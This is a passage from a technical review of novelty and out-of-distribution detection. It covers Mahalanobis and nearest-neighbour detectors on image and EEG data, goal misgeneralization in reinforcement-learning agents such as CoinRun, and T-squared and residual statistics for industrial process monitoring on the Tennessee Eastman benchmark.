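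On six of the eight collections, the effective rank was close to the number of classes. For example, a network trained to distinguish five kinds of kidney tissue had 2,048 features with an effective rank of about five, even though the collection held about 124,000 images. Training does not favor information that doesn't help a classifier separate its classes. All the tissue images share the same microscope style, so training tends to discard whatever marks an image as a microscope slide. Even in a network that started with richer features, the effective rank fell during training.

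If novel images also vary very little in the discarded directions, no distance on these features can recover the difference between novel and familiar images. Some of the difference remained on the six collapsed collections, where novel images varied more than familiar ones in the weak directions in 28 of 30 random class splits.

The same could happen with a driving network. If its task never required comparing speed with gap, its features might not encode the relation between them, and a Mahalanobis detector on those features could miss the fast, close car.

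To address this, Yang and colleagues trained their network to also predict features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, after removing the part of those features that separates the classes. With the Mahalanobis detector set to catch 95 per cent of images from other domains, the false-alarm rate fell from 25.6 to 13.9 per cent. For unseen classes within the same domain, it fell only from 70.1 to 59.1 per cent, which is far too high for most uses.

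### Brain recordings that look too normal

Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) altered EEG recordings in controlled ways and tested whether detectors flagged them. They used two hospital collections, TUAB (more than 2,300 people) and CAUEEG (1,122 people). They trained one network to recognise abnormal recordings and another to diagnose dementia.

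One change filtered out slow waves. Removing activity below 4 Hz gave the Mahalanobis detector a ROC-AUC of 0.32 on TUAB and 0.25 on CAUEEG. Raising the cutoff to 8 Hz, a more severe change, lowered these values to 0.29 and 0.15. The detector usually rated the altered recordings as more ordinary than the originals. A likely reason is that removing part of the signal moved the features towards the class means, and a distance from the mean can only flag states that move away from it. A better covariance estimate would probably not have helped.

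Another test is closer to joint novelty. Bomatter and Gouk fed the signals of some electrodes into the wrong channels, as can happen when someone plugs them in by hand. Each signal is still genuine, but the pattern across the scalp is wrong. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.58 and 0.60 on the two collections with two of the 19 channels swapped, and 0.78 and 0.80 with all the channels shuffled. Channels differ in their typical signals, so checking each channel alone might also detect some of these errors.

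Signal in the Noise, a detector they had helped to develop earlier, scored about 0.75 with two channels swapped and about 0.95 with all of them shuffled. It uses a generative model trained on the recordings themselves, without the diagnoses. The model converts a recording into random noise, and the detector checks whether the result looks like the noise used in training. The detector also scored about 0.75 on the 4 Hz filter, so the altered recordings did contain evidence of the change.

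### Nearest-neighbour and combined detectors

Nearest-neighbour distance often does better than Mahalanobis distance on the same kind of features. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, set each detector to accept 95 per cent of ordinary images. On a CIFAR-10 network, nearest-neighbour distance missed an average of 18.5 per cent of novel images across six collections, while Mahalanobis distance missed 44.6 per cent. On a CIFAR-100 network, the figures were 47.2 and 56.9 per cent respectively.

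Ghosal and colleagues also trained networks to predict each class from only its most relevant features. This lowered the nearest-neighbour figures to 15.0 and 31.3 per cent, and the Mahalanobis figures to 34.7 and 55.1.

The ranking varies, however. On the single-domain collections of Yang and colleagues, the standard networks gave 25.6 per cent false alarms with Mahalanobis distance and 35.0 per cent with nearest neighbours. Results for the Mahalanobis detector also differ between studies. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, quote a ROC-AUC of 0.586 for the standard Mahalanobis detector on novel images similar to CIFAR-10, whereas Linderman and colleagues obtained 0.854 with the same type of network. Different layers or preprocessing probably explain the gap, which is larger than most differences between methods.

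COMBOOD combines nearest-neighbour distance on the last hidden layer with Mahalanobis distance on only the largest and smallest value in each layer. A network with 20 layers therefore needs a covariance matrix for 40 features instead of hundreds. On images similar to the training images, the combination scored 0.911 for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.906 for nearest neighbours alone. For CIFAR-100 it scored lower than nearest neighbours, 0.788 compared with 0.802. On less similar images, it scored higher than nearest neighbours by 0.017 for CIFAR-10 and 0.035 for CIFAR-100.

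*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Mahalanobis distance but adjusts the covariance matrix for each new input. Outliers in the training data can stretch the matrix, as the dinosaurs did, so that novel inputs in the same direction look ordinary. The adjustment reduces the variance along the new input's direction, but only within the directions where training features vary least. The paper reports better results than earlier methods in most of its tests on CIFAR and ImageNet.

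### Whether classifier features can reveal novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better distance measure cannot fix these detectors. A feature-based detector measures whether an input's features are far from the training features, not whether the input comes from a different distribution. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped, and the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.537.

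They also argue that even when the features contain the difference, the detector cannot determine which features matter. Using the novel images to choose the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis ROC-AUC by more than 0.10 on average, but directions chosen for one kind of novel image worsened detection of other kinds.

In another test, they gradually replaced the covariance matrix of ImageNet features with the identity matrix. Detection kept improving even though the matrix described the training data less and less accurately. This does not contradict the chatbot study, which compared a matrix full of sampling noise with a reliable one. ImageNet has over a million images, so noise was a much smaller problem there. Instead, the correlations were a poor guide to how new classes differ from old ones.

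To estimate the errors that would remain whatever distance was used, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both ordinary and novel features. Even with features from a very large DINOv2 model, the classifier's ROC-AUC on the hardest ImageNet test was below 0.95. They call this error irreducible for any feature-based method, but that claim is too strong, because a classifier with curved boundaries might separate features that a linear one cannot.

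Li and colleagues extend the criticism to generative models. An input's probability under the training distribution does not determine whether it came from another distribution, because that also depends on its probability under the other one. This objection matters less for an agent that only needs to know whether its training data cover the current state, but the loss of information in the features matters just as much, because a state the agent has never encountered can have familiar features.

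Bomatter and Gouk partly reply to this in their EEG study. They agree that most scores from a classifier measure its uncertainty about the label instead of novelty, and they found that raw probabilities from a generative model can fail badly, with a ROC-AUC as low as 0.007 on recordings with the fast waves removed. But Signal in the Noise, built on the same generative model, scored 0.99 on those recordings.

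They then used both kinds of score together. On an equal mix of original recordings and recordings with the wrong sampling rate, the classifier was right 67.5 per cent of the time. When the system gave no answer if Signal in the Noise flagged the recording or the classifier's uncertainty was high, accuracy rose to 84.1 per cent on the remaining 43.7 per cent of recordings.

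## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents in new feature combinations

When a classifier misjudges an unfamiliar image, the immediate harm is usually one wrong label. An agent's actions also determine which states it encounters next, and an agent that maximises a reward will seek out any state whose reward is too high.

### Two tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a grid of cells in which a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test map was 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The experiment had two versions, which differed in what the robot could sense.

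In one version, each cell has four features, which indicate grass, dirt, target or lava. The lava indicator is 0 throughout training and becomes 1 at test. This is marginal novelty, and a range check would flag it.

The other version has six binary features, because two sensors each report grass, dirt or target. In training, both sensors are always right. At test, sensor A reports a lava cell as grass and sensor B reports it as a target. A range check accepts the cell because every feature took both of its values in training. The cell has joint novelty, though, because the two sensors never disagreed before.

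The baseline robot maximises the written reward literally. The alternative, inverse reward design, gives each possible set of true reward weights w a probability:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β wᵀφ) / Z(w)

Here φ is the average feature totals of the paths that the written reward produces on the training map, β is how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards, and Z(w) is a normalising term that also depends only on the training map. If two sets of weights give every training path the same reward, all the terms except the prior P(w) are equal, so the written reward can't change the relative probability of the two sets.

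The robot samples weights from this distribution and plans the path with the highest worst-case reward. In both versions, it entered lava in a smaller share of runs than the literal robot did.

A harder version replaced each cell's indicators with 50 numerical features whose distribution depended on the terrain. The results were similar when the designer fitted a linear reward directly to these features. All the methods did much worse when the reward relied on a terrain classifier instead, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target. Lava could be new both in single features and in combinations here, so this version doesn't separate the two kinds of novelty.

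Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that worst-case planning would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

### Why the training data cannot settle the reward

A small example shows the ambiguity. Let A and B be 1 if the respective sensor reports a target and 0 otherwise, and let the reward for arriving at a cell be w_A × A + w_B × B. Each step reduces the total reward by 0.05. In training, the readings are always (0, 0) or (1, 1), so if a target is worth 1, any weights with w_A + w_B = 1 fit the data.

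In the test, a real target is 14 steps away and a lava cell with readings (0, 1) is three steps away. The run ends when the robot reaches either cell.

| w_A | w_B | Total reward, target | Total reward, lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.15 |

All three weightings give the same value for the target but different values for the lava. A robot that takes the first row literally drives into the lava, and so does one that averages the three rows, because the lava averages 0.35. A robot that considers the worst row goes to the target.

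Weights of 2 and −1 fit the training data equally well and would give the lava −1.15. The worst case therefore depends on which weights the designer considers possible. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the general problem "goal-environment ambiguity".

Features that usually agree, but not always, leave a milder version of the problem. Suppose engineers estimate the weights of speed and gap by linear regression from n noisy ratings of training states. For standardised features and a reward with no constant term, the variance of the predicted reward at a state x is approximately

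σ² × D²(x) / n

where σ² is the variance of the noise and D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the training mean. With correlation 0.9, a thousand ratings and σ = 1, the standard error is 0.06 at (2, 2) and 0.28 at the fast, close state (2, −2). With correlation 0.99 it is still 0.06 at (2, 2), but 0.89 at (2, −2). For a linear reward, then, Mahalanobis distance directly measures how poorly the training data determine the reward at a state.

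### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

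Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, as the two sensors had in Lavaland. Unlike in Lavaland, the reward was correct, but the agent could have learned either goal from it.

Whether the moved coin is marginal or joint novelty depends on how one describes the state:

- If one feature is the coin's position as a fraction of the level's length, that feature was always near 1 in training. A coin in the middle is marginal novelty.
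- If the features are the agent's distances to the coin and to the end wall, both took many values in training but were always nearly equal. A nearby coin with a distant wall is joint novelty.
- If the features are pixels, a range check would almost certainly pass the image, because backgrounds and monsters already give each pixel a wide range.

A range check on the coin's relative position could catch the change, but an engineer would have to know in advance which relation might break.

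Agents sometimes collect the coin by accident, so the failure is hard to measure from scores alone. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of them, but a simple policy of moving or jumping right got it in 55.5 per cent.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The agent's behaviour and its value estimate therefore followed different substitutes for the coin.

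Another experiment shows that correlated features can leave a goal ambiguous even when the novelty is marginal. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Each object had one familiar property and one new one, and the training reward did not determine whether colour or shape mattered.

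### Adding the missing combinations

A few examples that separate the goals can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training can tolerate the wrong goal when such examples are rare. They also ran experiments in grid worlds, where agents trained on levels from an adversary pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained on randomly drawn levels, though some still did. The method also needs a correct reward in the rare levels, and a designer who never considered those levels may not have written one.

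Armstrong and colleagues kept two candidate rewards instead, "get the coin" and "go right". An agent that maximised the average of the two collected 65.4 per cent of the coins. When a person chose the right candidate from a pair of images, the figure rose to 71.7 per cent. Their proprietary algorithm formed the two candidates only after exploring 50 of the new levels without reward, so it needs access to the new combination before the agent has to act well in it.

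### Agents that ask for help

A detector could let an agent hand over control when it meets an unfamiliar state. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun levels where the coin had been moved. The agent could ask for help from a mentor, a second agent trained on such levels. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent got the coin when it asked for help at the same rate.

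Five rules made the agent ask for help when its choice of action looked uncertain, for example when its most probable action had a low probability. All five did better than never asking, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent rarely asked when it encountered the coin in the middle of a level. It asked most often at the end wall, after it had passed the coin. A wall without a coin is also an unseen combination, so the rules did respond to one, but too late to stop the agent from passing the coin.

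Trinh and colleagues then applied Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and scores new inputs by their distance from its centre. On raw images it barely beat the action-based rules. It did better on the agent's internal features, but the requests for help it triggered had no apparent connection with the coin. Asking for help at random times worked about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the action-based rules, probably because random requests also come early in the level.

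Two help-seeking policies were trained directly on levels with moved coins to find out how much better a method could do. Both far outperformed the detectors. The policy using raw images asked for help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy using the agent's internal features asked 6.1 per cent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 per cent when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many coins happened to be.

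Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. This goes further than the evidence, since a policy can succeed without using everything in its input, and Langosco and colleagues found that the coin occasionally influenced their critic's estimate. There is good evidence for the weaker conclusion that these features made the coin hard to use, just as a classifier's features can lose information its task doesn't require.

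*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a wider benchmark of 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot manipulation. It compares 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies for deciding when an expert should take over. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. Rules based on action uncertainty clearly beat Deep SVDD in ten of the 19 environments.

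Those results are weak evidence about joint novelty in particular. The changes between training and test include larger mazes, new block colours and harder levels. In CoinRun, the benchmark changes the difficulty, not the position of the coin. It also scores the reward left after subtracting a penalty for help, so a detector that correctly flags a harmless change would lose points.

### Detection rates on a simulated lander

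Mittag and colleagues measured detection directly, using an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The agent uses eight features, including position, velocity, tilt and whether each leg touches the ground. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs and tested them on 20 runs for each of nine faults. Each fault began a third of the way through the run. For seven of the faults, the table gives the best detector's ROC-AUC and the share of normal moments it would flag if set to catch 95 per cent of faulty ones.

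| Fault | Best detector | ROC-AUC | Normal moments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values shifted and spread out | Kernel density | 0.997 | 1% |
| Features shuffled across time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Movements enlarged | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 17% |
| Engine stuck on one action | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% |
| Movements gradually enlarged | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 49% |
| Readings delayed | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 85% |
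| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 88% |

The almost perfect detection of shuffled features could come from jumps in single features rather than from joint novelty. Shuffling across time keeps each feature's values but makes them jump about, and the winning detector summarises short stretches of the record, so it could detect those jumps. Swapping in the same feature from another normal run would be a cleaner test, since its path would stay smooth. Mahalanobis distance, which uses one moment at a time, did not lead on this fault and averaged only 0.649 over all nine faults.

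Delayed readings are a purer case of unfamiliar combinations. Every reported state is one the agent visited up to ten steps earlier, so even a perfect detector of unusual states would miss the delay. Only the combination of state, action and next state is unusual. The dynamics model makes several predictions of the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the distance from the observed next state to the closest prediction. It was the best of the eight detectors on this fault, but still unreliable.

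*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) also compares observations with a model's predictions and derives its alarm threshold from the model, so nobody has to set it by hand.

The alarm threshold mattered a great deal on the lander. Mittag and colleagues set the dynamics model's threshold at its highest score in a set of normal runs. The model had the best average ROC-AUC of the eight detectors, 0.874, but took an average of 272 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm, and it never raised one for the fault tied to the main engine. The time-series detector averaged 0.839 but needed only 49 steps. These figures come from one environment and one trained agent.

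### Robots and real scenes

In robotics, joint novelty is also called a semantic anomaly, which *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) defines as an unusual combination of observations that are each familiar. In its example, a car drives behind a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, and the car's display shows a stream of traffic lights passing by. The car recognises the lights correctly but wrongly treats them as working signals. The paper recreates the scene in a simulator and uses a language model to reason about the context.

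*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) replaces the language model with features from a general-purpose vision model. The method is meant to run fast enough for a robot and to locate the anomaly in the image, without examples of anomalies.

*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) reports high detection rates for novelty on a real robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot that inspected gauges in an office and at an industrial site. The unfamiliar cases were glare, shadows and blur, and the study did not deliberately include new combinations of familiar features. A person steered the robot, so the study does not test an agent pursuing a reward.

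They trained one video-prediction model on successful inspections and another on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. The system labels a video unfamiliar if its score from each model exceeds that model's threshold. The test used 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 unfamiliar cases. The table shows the percentage of each group that the system labelled correctly when the thresholds were set at different percentiles of the scores on separate calibration videos.

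| Score | Percentile | Unfamiliar | Known failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 90 | 91 | 92 | 91 |
| Prediction error | 95 | 77 | 89 | 76 |
| Prediction error | 100 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 90 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 95 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The prediction error here is the difference between the model's internal features for the predicted frame and for the real one. With the threshold set at the highest calibration score, as in a range check, the test based on this error missed every unfamiliar case. Higher thresholds also worsened results on successes, because more successes then fit the failure model as well.

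Ho and colleagues warn that the Mahalanobis score overfits the calibration videos, although its results look better. These results probably do not come from the same test videos as the other rows. The rates for successes and known failures match the percentiles exactly, as they would on the calibration videos, and 90 per cent of 45 videos is not a whole number.

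## Industrial process monitoring with T-squared and residual statistics

Factories have long relied on a form of range check called a control chart, which Walter Shewhart described in a 1931 book. An engineer plots one measurement over time between an upper and a lower limit, and looks for a fault when a point falls outside them. In a plant with many measurements, each has its own chart, with limits that don't depend on the other measurements.

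*Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes* (MacGregor and Kourti, 1995) illustrates the problem with two quality measurements that have a correlation of −0.94. Every lot of product falls within the 99 per cent limits on both single-variable charts, yet a customer complains about one lot and is happy with others that were further from target. When one measurement is plotted against the other, the bad lot lies clearly outside the ellipse of normal lots. With this correlation, a lot that is only 0.6 standard deviations above average in both measurements has a squared distance of 12, which exceeds the 99 per cent limit of 9.2. MacGregor and Kourti add that industry still relied almost entirely on single-variable charts for monitoring.

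### From bombsights to control charts

The statistician Harold Hotelling had already published a joint method in 1947, after wartime work on testing bombsights. In *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion*, he explains that each test bomb has a range error, along the aircraft's line of flight, and a deflection error to the side. The testers needed to decide which combinations of the two errors marked a bomb or its sight as defective.

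Deflection errors were distinctly larger than range errors, and the two may have been slightly correlated, so normal bombs fell in an elliptical pattern. An ellipse of constant probability density that holds 99 per cent of normal bombs covers less ground than a circle around the target that holds the same share, so if defective bombs scatter widely, fewer of them will land inside it by chance. For example, if deflection errors had twice the standard deviation of range errors, the circle would be about 50 per cent larger in area than the ellipse and would wrongly accept about 50 per cent more of these bombs. Hotelling notes that the ellipse is not the best boundary for every kind of defect.

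Hotelling's statistic is the squared Mahalanobis distance, calculated with the sample mean x̄ and sample covariance matrix S of n past observations:

T² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄)

For d normally distributed measurements and independent observations, MacGregor and Kourti give the control limit for a new observation as

limit = d(n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − d)) × F

where F is the value that an F distribution with d and n − d degrees of freedom exceeds with the chosen false-alarm probability. The first factor allows for errors in the estimates, and the formula gives the threshold of about 320 mentioned earlier for 100 features and 200 training states.

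### Splitting the distance in two

Chemical plants can have hundreds of sensors that respond to only a few underlying causes, which makes S almost impossible to invert reliably. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the standardised measurements with uncorrelated weighted sums. The first component has the largest variance of any weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1. Each later component has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier components.

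Let pᵢ be the weights of component i, tᵢ = pᵢᵀx its value for a state x, and λᵢ its variance. The weights are the eigenvectors of S, so S⁻¹ is the sum of the terms pᵢpᵢᵀ/λᵢ, and therefore

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + t_d²/λ_d

The last components have tiny variances and mostly contain noise. Dividing by those variances turns trivial deviations into alarms, as MacGregor and Kourti point out. Engineers therefore keep only the first a terms in T² and add up the remaining squares without dividing them:

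T²ₐ = t₁²/λ₁ + … + tₐ²/λₐ

Q = tₐ₊₁² + … + t_d² = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x̂ is the state rebuilt from the first a components, and Q, also called the squared prediction error (SPE), is the squared distance between the state and x̂. Alcala and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, set the limit for Q with a chi-square distribution scaled by θ₂/θ₁, with θ₁²/θ₂ degrees of freedom, where θ₁ is the sum of the discarded variances and θ₂ is the sum of their squares.

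Suppose three temperature sensors along a reactor rise and fall together, with every correlation equal to 0.9. The first component weights them equally and has variance 2.8, while the other two have variance 0.1 each. If we keep one component and take the true correlations as known, the 99 per cent limits are 6.6 for T² and 0.92 for Q.

| Standardised readings | T² (limit 6.6) | Q (limit 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
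| (1, 1, 1) | 1.1 | 0 |
| (2.8, 2.8, 2.8) | 8.4 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.1 | 2.7 |

In the second state, the whole reactor is unusually hot but the sensor readings are consistent with each other, so only T² raises an alarm. In the third, each reading is one standard deviation from its average, but one is inconsistent with the other two, so only Q raises an alarm. All three states would pass separate limits at −3 and 3. With a limit of 11.3, the full T² on all three components would detect the third state but miss the second. Running two tests at 1 per cent each gives a total false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent.

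Faults in a single sensor mostly break the usual correlations between sensors. Alcala and Qin simulated six sensors driven by three hidden variables and added a random error to one sensor at a time. The residual statistic Q detected 78.4 per cent of these faults, and T² detected 25.7 per cent.

*MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) still treats T² and Q as the industry standard and compares a new method with them. In *OperAItor* (2026), the two statistics determine when an AI agent steps in to run a simulated chemical process. The agent acts once either statistic has exceeded its threshold for three samples in a row. The 42 inputs include the controllers' outputs, so the statistics also respond when a controller works unusually hard to keep a reading steady. In the initial version, a pump-trip signal alone does not trigger the agent, so the agent would not respond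 to a fault that both statistics miss.

### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Researchers usually test these methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation of a chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. The simulated plant has a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper. Most studies use 21 faults and 52 variables (41 measurements and 11 settings that the controllers adjust). In the standard test files, each fault begins after eight hours of a 48-hour run.

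Rato and Reis (2013), in *Fault detection in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark process*, set every method's limits to give 1 per cent false alarms on a separate fault-free run. Their PCA model kept 17 components. They also tested their own method, which predicts the current readings from up to 17 earlier ones and monitors the prediction errors. The table gives the share of faulty moments each method detected for some of the faults, using the T²-type statistic for the new method.

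| Fault | T² | Q | Prediction from earlier readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, feed composition | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 4, reactor cooling water temperature | 0.218 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| 5, condenser cooling water temperature | 0.257 | 0.217 | 0.999 |
| 10, feed temperature | 0.367 | 0.154 | 0.956 |
| 19, unknown | 0.115 | 0.059 | 0.971 |
| 3, feed temperature, step | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| 9, feed temperature, random | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
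| 15, sticking condenser valve | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.385 |

Averaged over all 21 faults, T² detected 57 per cent of faulty moments, Q 60 per cent and the new statistic 84 per cent. T² did better than Q on ten faults, Q did better on another ten, and they tied on one, so a plant needs both. On fault 5, T² and Q fell back below their limits while the fault continued, probably because the plant's controllers had compensated, and an operator could wrongly conclude that the fault was over.

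These results do not show how many of the faults a range check would miss. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by including separate limits for each sensor, set at three standard deviations from its mean. On all 17 faults listed in the paper, these limits were more accurate than a version of PCA that uses only the reconstruction error.

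The comparison is doubtful, however, because accuracy also counts normal moments. In the standard files, a sixth of the moments precede the fault, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score about 17 per cent. The PCA method scored only 8.9 per cent on fault 19. If Ammar Khodja and colleagues used files of this kind, the method must have raised alarms in many normal moments, which suggests a badly set threshold.

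A third method in the same study predicts each sensor from all the others by linear regression and raises an alarm when the combined error is large. It outperformed the separate limits on 16 of the 17 faults. On fault 5 it scored 99.7 per cent and the separate limits scored 41.0, a gap too large for false alarms to explain. With the standard files, the separate limits must have missed at least half of the faulty moments. This is good evidence that during fault 5 the readings often stay within their usual ranges but no longer relate to each other in the usual way. On fault 4 the separate limits scored 87.1 per cent, so Q's success there probably does not depend on joint novelty.

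### Faults 3, 9 and 15

Researchers widely regard faults 3, 9 and 15 as undetectable and often leave them out, according to *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026). That paper includes them and reports an average ROC-AUC of 0.77 over 20 faults. Published figures are hard to compare, according to the paper, because studies use different faults, data splits and metrics.

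Zhang (2026) tested eight neural methods in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring*. The best, a network that learns which variables influence which others, detected 18, 17 and 22 per cent of the faulty time points for the three faults. On fault 3 it also raised an alarm at 13 per cent of the normal time points, so it barely distinguished faulty operation from normal operation.

Bin Shams, Budman and Duever, in *Fault detection using CUSUM based techniques*, explain that these faults hardly change the mean or variance of the readings. They detected all three by adding up small deviations over time. For an increase in a variable x with normal mean μ, the running sum is

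Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ − k)

where k is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from accumulating. For fault 3, they applied the sum to the flow of cooling water to the reactor, since the controller has to change that flow to hold the reactor's temperature steady. Detection took about 127 hours on average.

A joint version of the sum over all available measurements did not find the faults. The per-feature version did, but only after Bin Shams and colleagues used their knowledge of the plant to choose one variable for each fault. The approach would not help with a fault that does its damage within a few hours.

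### Evidence from working plants

There is much less evidence from real plants. MacGregor and Kourti analysed 25 batches from an industrial polymer reactor, each with ten process variables recorded at 83 time points. The producer had identified two batches as bad. A model built from the 23 good batches would have flagged both early in the run, hours before laboratory results on the product were available. In one of them, almost every Q value was outside the 95 per cent limit, and T² crossed its limit after 15 of the 83 time points.

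They describe this as a feasibility study and say that more than 50 good batches are usually needed. They do not report whether ten separate charts would have caught the same two batches.

*Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* (2026) applies PCA and autoencoders to an industrial olefins plant. The events it lists over about two months include a nearly two-week shutdown, a start-up and a cut in the production rate. Operators would probably notice most of these on individual charts. The sewer sensor that Pearson and colleagues studied is a better real-world example of joint novelty, because its readings stayed within their ordinary range.

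Good results on the simulator may not carry over to real plants. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) describes a benchmark of thirty detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process and two continuously operated pilot plants. Average scores on the real data were far below those usually published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best.

### Finding the faulty sensor

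T² and Q can detect a fault but don't identify the variables involved. Contribution plots are usually used for this, dividing the statistic among the variables. For Q, the contribution of variable i is (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)². In a simulated polyethylene reactor, MacGregor and Kourti found that the largest contributions came from the temperatures of the mixture leaving one section and the coolant entering it. Together these suggested poor heat transfer, and the cause was fouling in that section.

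However, a faulty reading also changes the rebuilt values of healthy sensors, an effect called smearing. In the example of three temperature sensors, the state (1, 1, −1) has contributions of 0.44, 0.44 and 1.78, so the third sensor appears faulty. That diagnosis is correct if the reactor is hot and the third sensor reads too low. But if the reactor is cool and the first two sensors read too high, the readings and the plot would be identical, and the third sensor would appear faulty even though it is the only healthy one.

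Alcala and Qin prove that a contribution plot can point to the wrong sensor even when only one is faulty and the error is very large. Suppose PCA discards a single component with weights 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33 for three sensors. The first sensor then has the largest contribution whichever sensor fails. If the third fails, the first sensor's contribution is nearly six times the third's.

Their alternative measures how far Q falls when a sensor's reading is replaced with the value that minimises Q. They prove that for a large fault in one sensor, no healthy sensor can score higher than the faulty one. Healthy sensors can tie with it, though, and all sensors tie when only one component is discarded. In their six-sensor simulation, among faults that Q detected, this method identified the right sensor 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 78.3 per cent for ordinary contributions to Q.

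In *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues found smearing in all three kinds of contribution they analysed. When two sensors were faulty, picking the readings furthest from their averages worked better than any of the three contributions. Ordinary contributions to Q identified the two faulty sensors in at most 7 per cent of cases. They advise engineers to detect faults jointly and then examine the variables one at a time, unless the principal components have a clear physical meaning.

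They simulated faults by adding errors to individual sensors, which favours this advice. The advice would not help with (1, 1, −1), where all three readings are equally far from average.

### Changes in normal operation

Catalysts age, raw materials vary and plants switch products, so a model of last year's normal operation can start to raise false alarms. An adaptive model updates its mean and covariance matrix from recent readings, but it can also adapt to slow faults. If the estimated mean moves 1 per cent of the way towards each new reading, a sensor that drifts by 0.01 standard deviations per reading will stay within about one standard deviation of the estimate, however far it drifts.

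A model can account for planned changes. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses versions of the Tennessee Eastman process that make two products in different proportions, such as 50/50 or 90/10. Flows, pressures and temperatures differ between these modes. A single model of all modes could accept readings typical of a 90/10 run during a 50/50 run. The paper calls this a "blind spot" and proposes autoencoders that take the current product into account.

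### Curved relations

PCA fits a flat surface to the data, but many physical relations are curved. In turbulent flow, for example, the pressure drop along a pipe grows roughly with the square of the flow. If both are 100 at the usual operating point, a straight line fitted there predicts a drop of 110 at a flow of 105, close to the true value of 110.25. At a flow of 50, the line predicts zero, but the true value is 25. This supports MacGregor and Kourti's view that linear models are usually enough for monitoring around one operating point. For batch processes, MacGregor and Kourti first subtract each variable's average course over time, which removes much of the curvature.

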